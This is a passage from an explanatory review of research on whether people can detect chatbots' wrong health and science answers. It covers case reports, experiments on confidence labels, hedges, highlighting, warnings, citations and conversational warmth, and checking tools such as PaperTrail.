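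People may also overrate how well they check. In Warren's survey, 95.4 per cent were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, and 44.7 per cent were quite or extremely confident. The readers tested by Steyvers and colleagues were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they could not look anything up, so the comparison is slightly unfair to people who do. But only 38.9 per cent of Warren's respondents named high stakes as a reason for checking, which suggests that many people might not take more care over a medical question than over a recipe.

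### The man who replaced salt with bromide

Case reports can follow one person from a chatbot's answer to its consequences, which surveys can't do. The doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described the best-known case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became increasingly paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to leave, and the hospital detained him for psychiatric treatment.

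He later said he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide was once a common sedative, but it accumulates in the body and can cause these symptoms. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered and left hospital after three weeks.

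The poisoning and its chemical cause are well documented, but ChatGPT's part in it is much less certain because the doctors never saw the conversation. They had only the patient's account, and he had been psychotic shortly before he gave it. They couldn't tell what he had asked, whether he had mentioned that he meant to eat the substitute, or whether he had ignored a warning in the answer. They inferred from the dates that he had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0.

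The doctors then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why the doctors wanted to know. This makes the man's story more believable, but it can't replace the missing transcript, because a chatbot may answer even the same question differently each time.

ChatGPT may have recommended bromide as a food, which would be a dangerous error. Or it may have correctly answered a question about chemistry, since bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, and the man may have applied the answer to his diet. An audit that checked each statement for accuracy would catch the first failure but miss the second, which the chatbot could have prevented by asking what the substitute was for. The man had studied nutrition at college and was experimenting on himself, so he might have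 tried something similar after an ordinary web search.

### The finding that was never there

In the second case, described in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026), Illingworth asked Claude in April to summarise a study that he had published with Kirsten Jack in 2018. They had run poetry workshops on environmental change with a group of people living with mental health needs in Manchester and a group of refugees and asylum seekers in Bristol, and had analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought. Claude's summary stated that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 per cent, which Illingworth already knew was false.

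The study had not examined memory, and 27 per cent appears nowhere in it. Claude also got the year wrong. Illingworth writes that he caught the error only because the paper was his own, since the summary was well written and such a precise figure "makes a sentence feel checked". Most of the errors in Peters and Chin-Yee's audit were broader versions of real findings. Claude invented this one entirely, but almost any reader who didn't open the paper would still have missed it.

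Illingworth knows what the paper contains, so the summary was certainly wrong. The cause is less clear because he doesn't publish the prompt or say whether he gave Claude the text. An invented result is not very surprising if Claude had only the title, but it is much more serious if Claude had the whole paper, and more relevant to what happens when an ordinary user uploads a document. Nobody was harmed, so the case is evidence about a chatbot's output and not about readers' decisions.

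He reports that in his own use invented references have "pretty much stopped", and that the usual problem now is a summary that cites a real source but overstates its findings, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. He advises readers to ask the chatbot for the original source of every number or claim they plan to repeat, along with the exact sentence that supports it, and then to open the source. He estimates that this takes about two minutes. That should be enough for anyone to find that a number, such as 27 per cent, isn't in the paper. Overstatement is harder for a non-expert to catch, because the number will be in the paper and the reader has to know what kind of study could justify the claim made from it.

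### Why cases cannot give a rate of harm

A single case can prove that something is possible, as Illingworth's does by showing that a leading chatbot in 2026 could invent a result. A case can also suggest what to test, such as whether chatbots ask about a user's purpose before naming a chemical. Estimating how often such things happen requires knowing how many people asked similar questions and what happened to them.

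A single published report of bromide poisoning reveals little about how often people who use chatbots for health questions come to serious harm. OpenAI counts 40 million such users a day. If one in a million of them came to serious harm each day, there would be about 14,600 victims a year, compared with about 15 if the rate were one in a billion. One published case is compatible with either figure.

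Collecting more reports wouldn't solve the problem, because doctors publish unusual cases. The bromide poisoning was worth writing up because the condition is now rare, and a blood test revealed its cause. If a chatbot reassures someone about a lump and they see a doctor four months late, they look like any other late patient, and the doctor may never think to ask about a chatbot. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent bizarre harms and miss ordinary ones. They also miss benefits, since journals are unlikely to report a case in which ChatGPT told a man not to eat bromide.

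The companies' records have the opposite weakness. Microsoft's cover half a million conversations, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see whether users later sought care or made better decisions. They propose linking what people ask to the quality of the answers and to what happens afterwards. With people's consent, such a study could follow everyone who asked a certain kind of question, including those for whom nothing went wrong.

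## Experiments on confidence labels, hedged wording and warnings

Readers are poor at spotting a chatbot's wrong answers and seldom check them, so developers have tried marking the doubtful ones. These marks, which researchers call factuality indicators, may be "low confidence" labels, percentages, coloured passages or phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

A low-confidence label, hedge or warning is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, readers understand it, and it reduces their reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones. Without that last condition, readers lose about as much good advice as bad. A warning printed under every answer can't help readers tell wrong answers from right ones, though it may make them more careful in general.

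In most experiments, the researchers add the confidence labels, hedged wording or warnings themselves, either at random or with perfect accuracy, and study how people react. These experiments don't test how well a chatbot places them.

### What people take "confidence" to mean

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant, and several switched between meanings during the interview. This matters because someone who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" has less reason to check the answer than someone who reads it as a 15 per cent chance of error.

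Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to "high" and "low" labels because numbers seemed more exact. They could tolerate a correct answer marked as doubtful, but not a wrong one marked as confident. One said the latter would make them "very mad" and they would probably stop using AI. The interviewees were all aged 16 to 29, so older users may see things differently.

The team then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. The answer was wrong in half of the conditions. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

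Some people saw no indicator. Others saw a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), the same information as the label in a more prominent bubble, source icons, or source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree". The confidence level shown was unrelated to whether the answer was right. The table shows how people who saw a confidence level rated the accuracy of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

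| | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| Answers marked as high confidence | 3.77 |
| Answers marked as low confidence | 3.62 |

A high-confidence mark therefore raised an answer's perceived accuracy by about as much as being right did. The effect of the mark did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. These figures imply that if a chatbot marked all of its right answers and none of its wrong ones, the gap in perceived accuracy between them would double from 0.15 to 0.3 points, which is still small on a five-point scale.

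The comparison between types of indicator is less informative. Labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, which most interviewees had preferred, and no type differed significantly from showing no indicator. But the average for each type combines people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence, so an indicator that raised trust in one group and lowered it equally in the other would appear to have no effect.

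Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points if it was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right, and the type of indicator no longer made a difference. People who know that an answer is wrong don't need a warning, so this result doesn't show that indicators are useless. Outside an experiment, a patient may never learn whether the answer was right. Trust fell further after a high-confidence mark than after a low-confidence one, and Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should err on the side of expressing less confidence. Some of the extra fall may reflect the higher trust that people started with.

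Whatever the confidence indicator, people rated medical answers as slightly less accurate (3.60) than answers about gardening (3.73) or mathematics (3.75). Every medical answer told the reader to consult a professional, which may have lowered the ratings. Warren and colleagues write that confidence indicators seemed less effective for medical answers, but in their analysis of perceived accuracy, the indicators' effect did not differ significantly between topics.

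The experiment measured perceptions, not decisions. People who only rate a screenshot have little reason to study a label, so the effects might be larger when someone has to act on the answer. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, though the results don't make a strong case for indicators.

### Hedges in the wording of an answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied how people used hedged AI answers. They had 404 Americans answer eight difficult yes/no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Of these, 114 worked without AI. The rest also saw a fictional search engine's answers, which the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

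One group saw no hedges. In the other two groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. The second group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the third saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
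| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI (agreement by coincidence) | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the system by 6 points and raised their accuracy by 9 points. People who saw the hedges still did no better than people without AI, but the system was wrong half the time, so the comparison was unfavorable to AI.

Kim and colleagues conclude that phrasing matters because first-person hedges had significant effects and impersonal ones did not. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other in their effects on agreement or accuracy. The clearest difference was that people who had seen first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again.

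Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group gives a more complicated picture. The figures below are the percentages of people who answered correctly.

| | System right, no hedge | System right, hedge | System wrong, no hedge | System wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Here the impersonal hedges had larger effects than the first-person ones. They raised accuracy by 15 points when the system was wrong, but lowered it by almost as much, 12 points, when the system was right. First-person hedges raised accuracy by 8 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by only 3 when it was right.

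First-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of answers without one. When the system was wrong and didn't hedge, 43.6 per cent of people in the first-person group answered correctly, compared with 33.0 per cent of people who never saw a hedge. The group that saw impersonal hedges showed no such improvement. People's explanations for the hedges fit this pattern. In the first-person group, 21 per cent attributed them to the system's own limitations, compared with 7 per cent of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. These analyses were exploratory and the estimates are rough, so the pattern needs testing again.

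Randomly placed hedges seem to have helped partly by prompting people to check the answer. When an answer had a first-person hedge, 34 per cent of people said they had done their own internet search, compared with 23 per cent when it had no hedge. The results of the group without AI show that searching worked well for these questions. A badly placed hedge can therefore help readers who can find the answer elsewhere, but someone asking about conflicting trials may search for an hour and still not know the answer.

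Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for different opening phrases. The rate was 4 per cent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80 per cent for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96 per cent for "I am certain it's". Even "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, had a rate of 68 per cent, so people seem to take the absence of a hedge as a sign that the answer is safe. The rates are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may be partly chance.

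In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people still agreed with more than 70 per cent of hedged answers. The results may differ because the tasks were different, or because each hedge in this experiment introduced a full answer with linked sources. Readers may give more weight to a well-written paragraph than to the "I'm not sure" before it.

### Marking or removing doubtful passages

An answer about research usually contains many claims, and a single label for the whole answer can't show which are doubtful. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of marking individual claims in two experiments with 208 people. In the first, 104 employees of IBM, where the researchers also worked, read an answer about Beyoncé's films that was roughly half wrong, with a source text beside it for comparison.

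People preferred a version that coloured every phrase on a scale from red (false) to green (true). They trusted it more than the unmarked version and found it easier to check. But the researchers worked out the scores behind the colours by hand, so the colours were more dependable than a real system's would be. The researchers also asked how easy checking felt, but didn't test whether people judged the claims correctly.

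The increase in trust may be reasonable even though the answer was half wrong, because participants were rating the AI system, and a system that marks its own errors arguably deserves more trust. An earlier report by the same team, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), found that trust fell among people who had first thought the answer accurate and rose among those who had not. The fall looks like better calibration, but both changes may partly reflect the tendency of people who give an unusually high or low rating to move towards the middle when they rate again. Everyone saw the unmarked version first, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the change came from the colours.

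In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) asked 148 people at their company to imagine being journalists and read short biographies by ChatGPT, in which an average of 43 per cent of the facts were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a particular statement was correct, and they could check the person's Wikipedia page. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Trust (1 to 5) | Opened Wikipedia |
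|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| False parts removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

Human checkers had already labelled every fact, so a reader who understood the highlights could have got nearly every question right. Yet people who saw the false parts highlighted scored lowest, significantly below the last two groups in the table but not significantly below the unmarked group. They also opened Wikipedia least often. This may be chance, or some may have thought the highlighting made checking unnecessary.

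Removing the false parts or making them vague gave better results, and the extra trust was justified because those biographies contained no known errors. But this also made the test easier, because people no longer had a false sentence to agree with. As Do and Geyer acknowledge, a real system would sometimes remove true statements and leave false ones, and readers would have no way to tell.

Vague wording can make a summary of research too general. One example in Do and Geyer's study changes "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". If a chatbot treated the dulaglutide trial in the same way, it might drop the dose and the 26 weeks, leaving the kind of overgeneralised claim that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as an error. Do and Geyer say that medical decisions may need precise details, so vagueness is a poor choice there.

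Highlighting uncertain words can also discourage people from following good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some people saw the advice unchanged. Others saw it with a disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or without a direct answer.

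The changes reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on the advice in general, including when it was useful. Warren and colleagues cite the study as evidence that highlighting makes people more likely to reject correct answers. That is fair, but the other changes had the same problem, and highlighting changed reliance the least of the three. Highlighting worked much better in Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment, but the marks there tended to fall on real errors.

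Only the disclaimer helped people rely on the advice at the right times, and only on the logic questions. A disclaimer doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it may have worked by making people think harder. Thinking harder would help with a logic puzzle but not with a jar of beans, where there is little to reason about. It would also be of limited help to a non-expert who lacks the knowledge to judge a medical claim.

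Some systems highlight the facts that support an answer instead of the doubtful parts. *HoT* (2025), which proposes one such method, warns that the highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers. As a possible remedy, the researchers had a second model rate its confidence in each highlight across 240 answers, half of them wrong. It gave a low rating to 13.8 per cent of highlights in wrong answers and 6.0 per cent in right ones. It gave a high rating to 73.0 per cent of highlights in wrong answers and 79.2 per cent in right ones. A low rating would therefore be a useful warning, but a high one would reassure people for almost no reason, because if right and wrong answers had equal numbers of highlights, 48 of every 100 with a high rating would belong to wrong answers.

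### Warnings more specific than "AI can make mistakes"

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a detailed warning would work better than the usual one-line disclaimer. They randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups, one of which saw only the disclaimer. The other four first read cards that each described a risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. The cards covered either the general risks of language models or the risks of using them for health. Two of these four groups also learned about features of the models that contribute to the risks, such as the role of probability in generating text.

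All five groups then looked at the same five health conversations and rated their trust in chatbots for health information. Trust averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read the cards and 3.13 among those who had not. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work had no significant effect. The cards also made chatbots less attractive relative to web search for medical questions and for advice on living with an illness or impairment. They made no clear difference for companionship, where people in every group preferred the chatbot.

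The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, although the researchers had expected them to. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. This may not be a bad result, because someone who has just learned that a chatbot's mistakes can be hard to spot has good reason to feel less sure.

The study did not measure whether people relied on chatbots when they should. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also describe the cards as a way to correct miscalibrated trust. They did not compare trust with the accuracy of the chatbots' answers, so we can't tell whether a trust rating of 3.13 was too high or 2.73 too low. The best evidence for their interpretation is that people who knew the least about language models initially trusted them most, and the cards lowered trust most in this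 group. However, the knowledge score came from only two questions, and the result was one of three significant findings from ten exploratory tests.

The fall in trust may also be larger than a real product could achieve. Participants had to read each card for at least five seconds, and the cards made it fairly obvious what the researchers thought about trusting chatbots. In their comments, many people wrote that they would be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

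### Whether the model is uncertain in the right places

If readers can't check an answer, a hedge helps only if the model is more likely to hedge when it is wrong. How much more likely depends on how good the model is, because an accurate chatbot has many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to catch. Hedging improves people's answers overall when

(hedge rate on wrong answers / hedge rate on right answers) > (share right × loss per hedged right answer) / (share wrong × gain per hedged wrong answer)

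In Kim and colleagues' study, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the system was right. An impersonal hedge raised it by 15.2 points and lowered it by 11.7. The table uses these rough values to estimate how many times as often a chatbot would have to hedge its wrong answers as its right ones for the gains to offset the losses, assuming that people would react the same way to more accurate chatbots.

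| Chatbot gets right | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| 95% | 6.8 | 14.6 |

Random hedging marks right and wrong answers equally often, so its ratio is 1. At the experiment's accuracy of 50 per cent, a ratio of 1 is enough for either kind of hedge to help. For a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time, random hedging would do more harm than good. The required ratio would be lower if following a wrong answer did more harm than rejecting a right one, as it often would for questions about drug doses.

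Models' internal confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to meet some of these targets. Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-4o's had a discrimination score of 78 per cent. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, with a lower average for wrong ones, a chatbot that hedged 10 per cent of its right answers would hedge about 42 per cent of its wrong ones, a ratio of 4.2. That ratio meets the target for first-person hedges if the chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time, but not if it is right 95 per cent of the time. Hedging only 2 per cent of right answers would double the ratio but leave more than 80 per cent of wrong answers unhedged.

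A chatbot also has to put its internal confidence into words, and developers have written rules about this. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. In its Model Spec, as revised in 2025, OpenAI asks for a hedge when the uncertainty should affect what the user does. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

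Anthropic's rule is about honesty, so a model could follow it perfectly and still mislead people if its internal confidence didn't reliably indicate whether it was right. OpenAI's ranking accounts for correctness but doesn't specify how many hedged right answers are worth accepting to avoid one confident wrong answer. The right trade-off depends on the question, since a needless hedge about a snake plant does very little harm, but one about an essential medicine might lead someone to stop taking it.

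Artificial Analysis' guessing rates partly test whether models follow such rules. GPT-6.2 Astra often guessed when it could have declined, although OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one. This doesn't prove that the model broke the rule, because a model can't identify in advance which of its guesses will be wrong. The rate also doesn't show whether the model hedged those guesses, or whether a reader would have noticed any hedging.

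Microsoft's design guidance for AI products, citing Kim and colleagues, suggests first-person hedges as one way to reduce overreliance. Its examples include "I'm not sure, but it seems" and "I am 60% confident that". It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users. This is sensible because a phrase that helps people using a system that is wrong half the time could make things worse for people using a much more accurate one.

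## Experiments on sources, checking tools and conversational style

A chatbot's hedges are useful only to the extent that they appear where it is likely to be wrong. With a link to a source, readers can check for themselves whether the study found what the chatbot claims. But a link also makes an answer look well founded to people who never open it. *Just Checking* (2025), a blog post about trust in AI, reports that Li and Aral (2025) found that people trusted AI-written content more when it came with citations, even if these were wrong or made up.

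Adding citations could therefore make readers better or worse at judging answers, depending on how many readers check the citations and how much more the rest trust the answers because of them.

### Sources and explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both effects on 308 American adults. (Kim also led the experiment on hedges.) Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, and the researchers kept only those that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly. One was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. (About half do.)

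Some of Theta's answers were a single sentence. Others came with a paragraph of explanation from ChatGPT, three links that the AI search engine Perplexity had found, or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta and how confident they were in their own answers, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
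|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

*("Right" and "wrong" refer to Theta's answer throughout.)*

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta, whether its answer was right or wrong. Adding sources to a one-sentence answer was more useful, because it raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

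Chatbots rarely answer in one sentence, though, so it is more realistic to compare the rows with an explanation. In those rows, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 6 points and raised agreement with right ones by less than 2. People who saw both an explanation and sources still accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones, and got 51.5 per cent of the questions right overall, about the same as chance.

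The choice of questions partly explains this. Most people's first guess was wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones. On easier questions, people would presumably have rejected more of the errors. Questions about research can have the same problem, for instance when a useless treatment sounds as if it should work.

Sources also raised confidence in every comparison. When Theta gave a wrong one-sentence answer, adding links raised people's confidence by half a point, even though they agreed with the answer less often. Many participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had disagreed with Theta because it gave no links.

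Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83 per cent of the time when it did not. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so the questions may have differed in other ways. Readers could spot these contradictions without any outside reading, yet most people missed or ignored them. Kim and colleagues point out that contradictions would be harder to spot in a long, technical answer, where readers may need specialist knowledge to see that two statements conflict.

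### How often people open the sources

Theta offered sources on 1,232 occasions, and people opened at least one on 318 of them, about a quarter. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time sources were offered. The next table separates the occasions when people opened a source from those when they didn't.

| | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
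|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| Sources offered, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 63.0% |

People who opened a source were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who clicks. Even those who opened a source accepted 63 per cent of the wrong answers, which is a lot given that the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some people may have skimmed a page, or opened one that didn't settle the question.

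Real sources may be less helpful. For example, if a chatbot took its claim about stem cells from a clinic that sells them, a reader who opens the link will find the same claim there.

People who saw links but didn't click them accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw no links, although the difference is small enough to be chance. This is some evidence that seeing links doesn't by itself make people more gullible, but people may have skipped the links mainly when they thought they knew the answer. Li and Aral's finding was about trust, which can rise without any change in which answers people accept.

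In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, whose first answer was right half the time. Participants could check the answers however they liked, including by questioning the chatbot, opening its links, searching the web or consulting another AI. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, which is better evidence of how they checked than asking them afterwards.

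People still accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. Whether they checked depended more on how far they already trusted chatbots than on the answer itself. Some checked regardless of the context, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Both habits are inefficient because checking is most useful when the answer is doubtful. Overreliance may be greater than the results suggest, because the researchers excluded anyone who chose the chatbot's answer every time and finished within five minutes. Some of those people may have been careless survey-takers, but others may have been the overreliant users the study was about.

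When people did check, they almost never used the chatbot's citations, and most looked for information on their own. The chatbot's links made up only 1 per cent of the pages they visited, not counting AI tools.

Visiting ordinary web pages did not predict more accurate answers, while consulting another AI did. These results don't support general advice. The researchers chose each wrong answer because it was the most common misleading one in search results, so a search would often turn up the same mistake. Why consulting a second AI predicted more accurate answers is less clear, because the researchers also looked for questions that chatbots tend to get wrong. People decided for themselves whether to consult one, so those who did may have been more careful.

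### Matching each claim to its evidence

A link usually leads to a whole paper, but the reader needs only one or two sentences from it. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *PaperTrail*, that looks for those sentences and also shows what the chatbot left out.

Before a user asks a question, a language model lists the separate claims in each paper, paragraph by paragraph. The software pairs each claim with the sentences in the paper closest to it in meaning. When the user asks a question, one model answers it from the papers and another splits the answer into claims. The system then selects the papers' claims that are relevant to the question and matches them with the claims in the answer.

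The user sees the result beside the answer. Teal cards show the relevant claims that the answer included, each with its evidence, and red cards show those it omitted. A bar shows the share of relevant claims included. The system also flags supposed evidence in the answer that doesn't resemble the evidence the system found in the papers.

The red cards could in principle expose the kind of error that Peters and Chin-Yee found. If a summary did not mention that the dulaglutide trial lasted 26 weeks, a red card could show this limit, but only if the system had extracted it as part of a claim and judged it relevant. In a test of extraction on 50 biomedical abstracts, the system recovered 88 per cent of the claims that human annotators had marked. The test did not cover matching, which determines whether a card is teal or red.

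Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, where two of the researchers also work. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written on four papers about missions to Mars. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other, in which clicking a sentence of the chatbot's answer showed the passage it came from.

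Trust in the language model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface, but participants' reliance on it did not differ detectably. The researchers measured reliance by how closely the finished text resembled the draft, with 1 meaning no edits, and the averages were 0.75 and 0.73 respectively. Participants were also about equally confident in their work with either interface.

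Martin-Boyle and colleagues think people became more sceptical but lacked the time and energy to act on their scepticism. Participants' comments support this, since more than half complained about time. They had been told to aim for 20 minutes per draft, and one admitted relying on the AI more because of the limit.

The way reliance was measured may also explain this result. PaperTrail's cards described the chatbot's answers, but participants edited a separate draft that had no cards. To improve the draft, a participant had to ask the right question, study the cards and apply the correction to the draft. A participant who checked the draft, found it sound and left it alone would also have counted as relying on it heavily. One person asked several questions to verify the content and made no edits.

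The study also does not show whether the fall in trust was deserved. That would require knowing how accurate the chatbot's answers were, or whether the finished texts contained fewer errors. The ordinary interface was better than what most people have, because it showed the exact passage behind a sentence. PaperTrail might do better against a plain list of links.

All of the users were researchers or research engineers, and 24 of the 26 had a master's degree or doctorate. The team excluded anyone who knew the four papers well, so the users resembled lay readers in one respect. But they understood how arguments in scientific papers work, and many still found the screen cluttered. Non-experts would probably struggle more, especially with the red cards. Any short answer omits many claims, and most of these omissions are harmless. Readers need some training to recognise that the length of a trial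 matters more than the name of the statistical test.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine has to decide whether to believe the answer or ask a pharmacist. A fall in trust might change that decision more easily than it changed the NASA researchers' editing, but PaperTrail would have to be tested on such people to find out.

### Friendly chatbots and a button for checking

Readers also respond to a chatbot's manner, which has nothing to do with the evidence. In *Chat but Verify*, a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, Liao and Sundar randomly assigned 477 people to eight groups. The groups differed in how conversational the chatbot was and in what opportunity they had to check its claims.

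The participants, all American adults, believed they were testing a new health assistant called Aida, but its replies followed a script. According to the Russian newspaper Век, in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the conversational version of Aida greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. The plainer version did none of this. Both gave false health information. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that one of the claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

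People trusted the conversational Aida more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to its chatty behaviour, which made people less likely to apply to Aida the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and don't notice emotions. The chatty behaviour did not make people think that Aida was more accurate or objective, so it seems to have increased trust only by removing a reason for distrust.

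This explanation is plausible but unsettled. The experiment varied Aida's style and then measured what people thought of machines, so something else about the style may have both raised trust and softened those opinions. In an earlier conference abstract about the same 477 people, Liao and Sundar gave a different mechanism, social presence, roughly the sense of being with another person. The two ideas overlap, but the change in explanation is a reason to be more confident that the style raised trust than about why it did.

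Four groups differed in whether and how they could check Aida's claim. The first group had no way to check it, and the second saw only a cue that checking might be wise. McVerry describes this cue as a small warning icon, while Век describes it as a button that didn't work. The third group had to press a button that checked the claim before they could continue, and the fourth could press the button or skip it.

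The cue had almost no effect. People who used the button found the false claims less credible and trusted Aida less. The required button is the stronger test, because even people who wouldn't have chosen to check had to. When the button was optional, 61 of 122 people pressed it, a higher rate than for Theta's links. But pressing a button is much less work than reading a web page, and people who think they are testing a prototype may be unusually willing to try its features.

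Every claim that people could check was false, so the tool never confirmed one. The experiment therefore can't show whether confirming a true answer would restore trust in it, or what would happen if the tool was wrong. It also can't show whether the friendly style made people worse at telling true claims from false ones. If that style raised trust in true claims just as much, a plainer chatbot would only make people more suspicious of true and false claims alike.

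Yazan and colleagues tested a chatbot that gave both right and wrong answers. Half of the participants saw a warm version, which rewrote the neutral answers without changing the facts. It opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more than with the neutral one. This suggests that warmth made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and did not just raise their trust in general. However, the questions were about topics such as forests and investment funds, and nobody's health was at risk.

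Making a chatbot less warm may also be harder than expected. Participants rated even the neutral version 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm version. Liao and Sundar are concerned about warmth in health advice, where accuracy matters more than companionship, but they don't want chatbots to be cold in every setting.

### What checking costs the reader

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source spent 2.1 minutes on the question and answered correctly 60.1 per cent of the time. Those who were offered sources but didn't open any spent 1.1 minutes and answered correctly 49.2 per cent of the time. Even if clicking caused the whole difference in accuracy, each additional right answer took more than nine minutes of extra work. That time is well spent when someone is deciding whether to stop a medicine, but not when they are checking a piece of trivia.

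Checking would take longer for research, because readers can't find an answer in a clinical trial as quickly as in a page of population figures, and a typical chatbot answer contains several claims. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88 per cent of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking, which is more than anyone will check.

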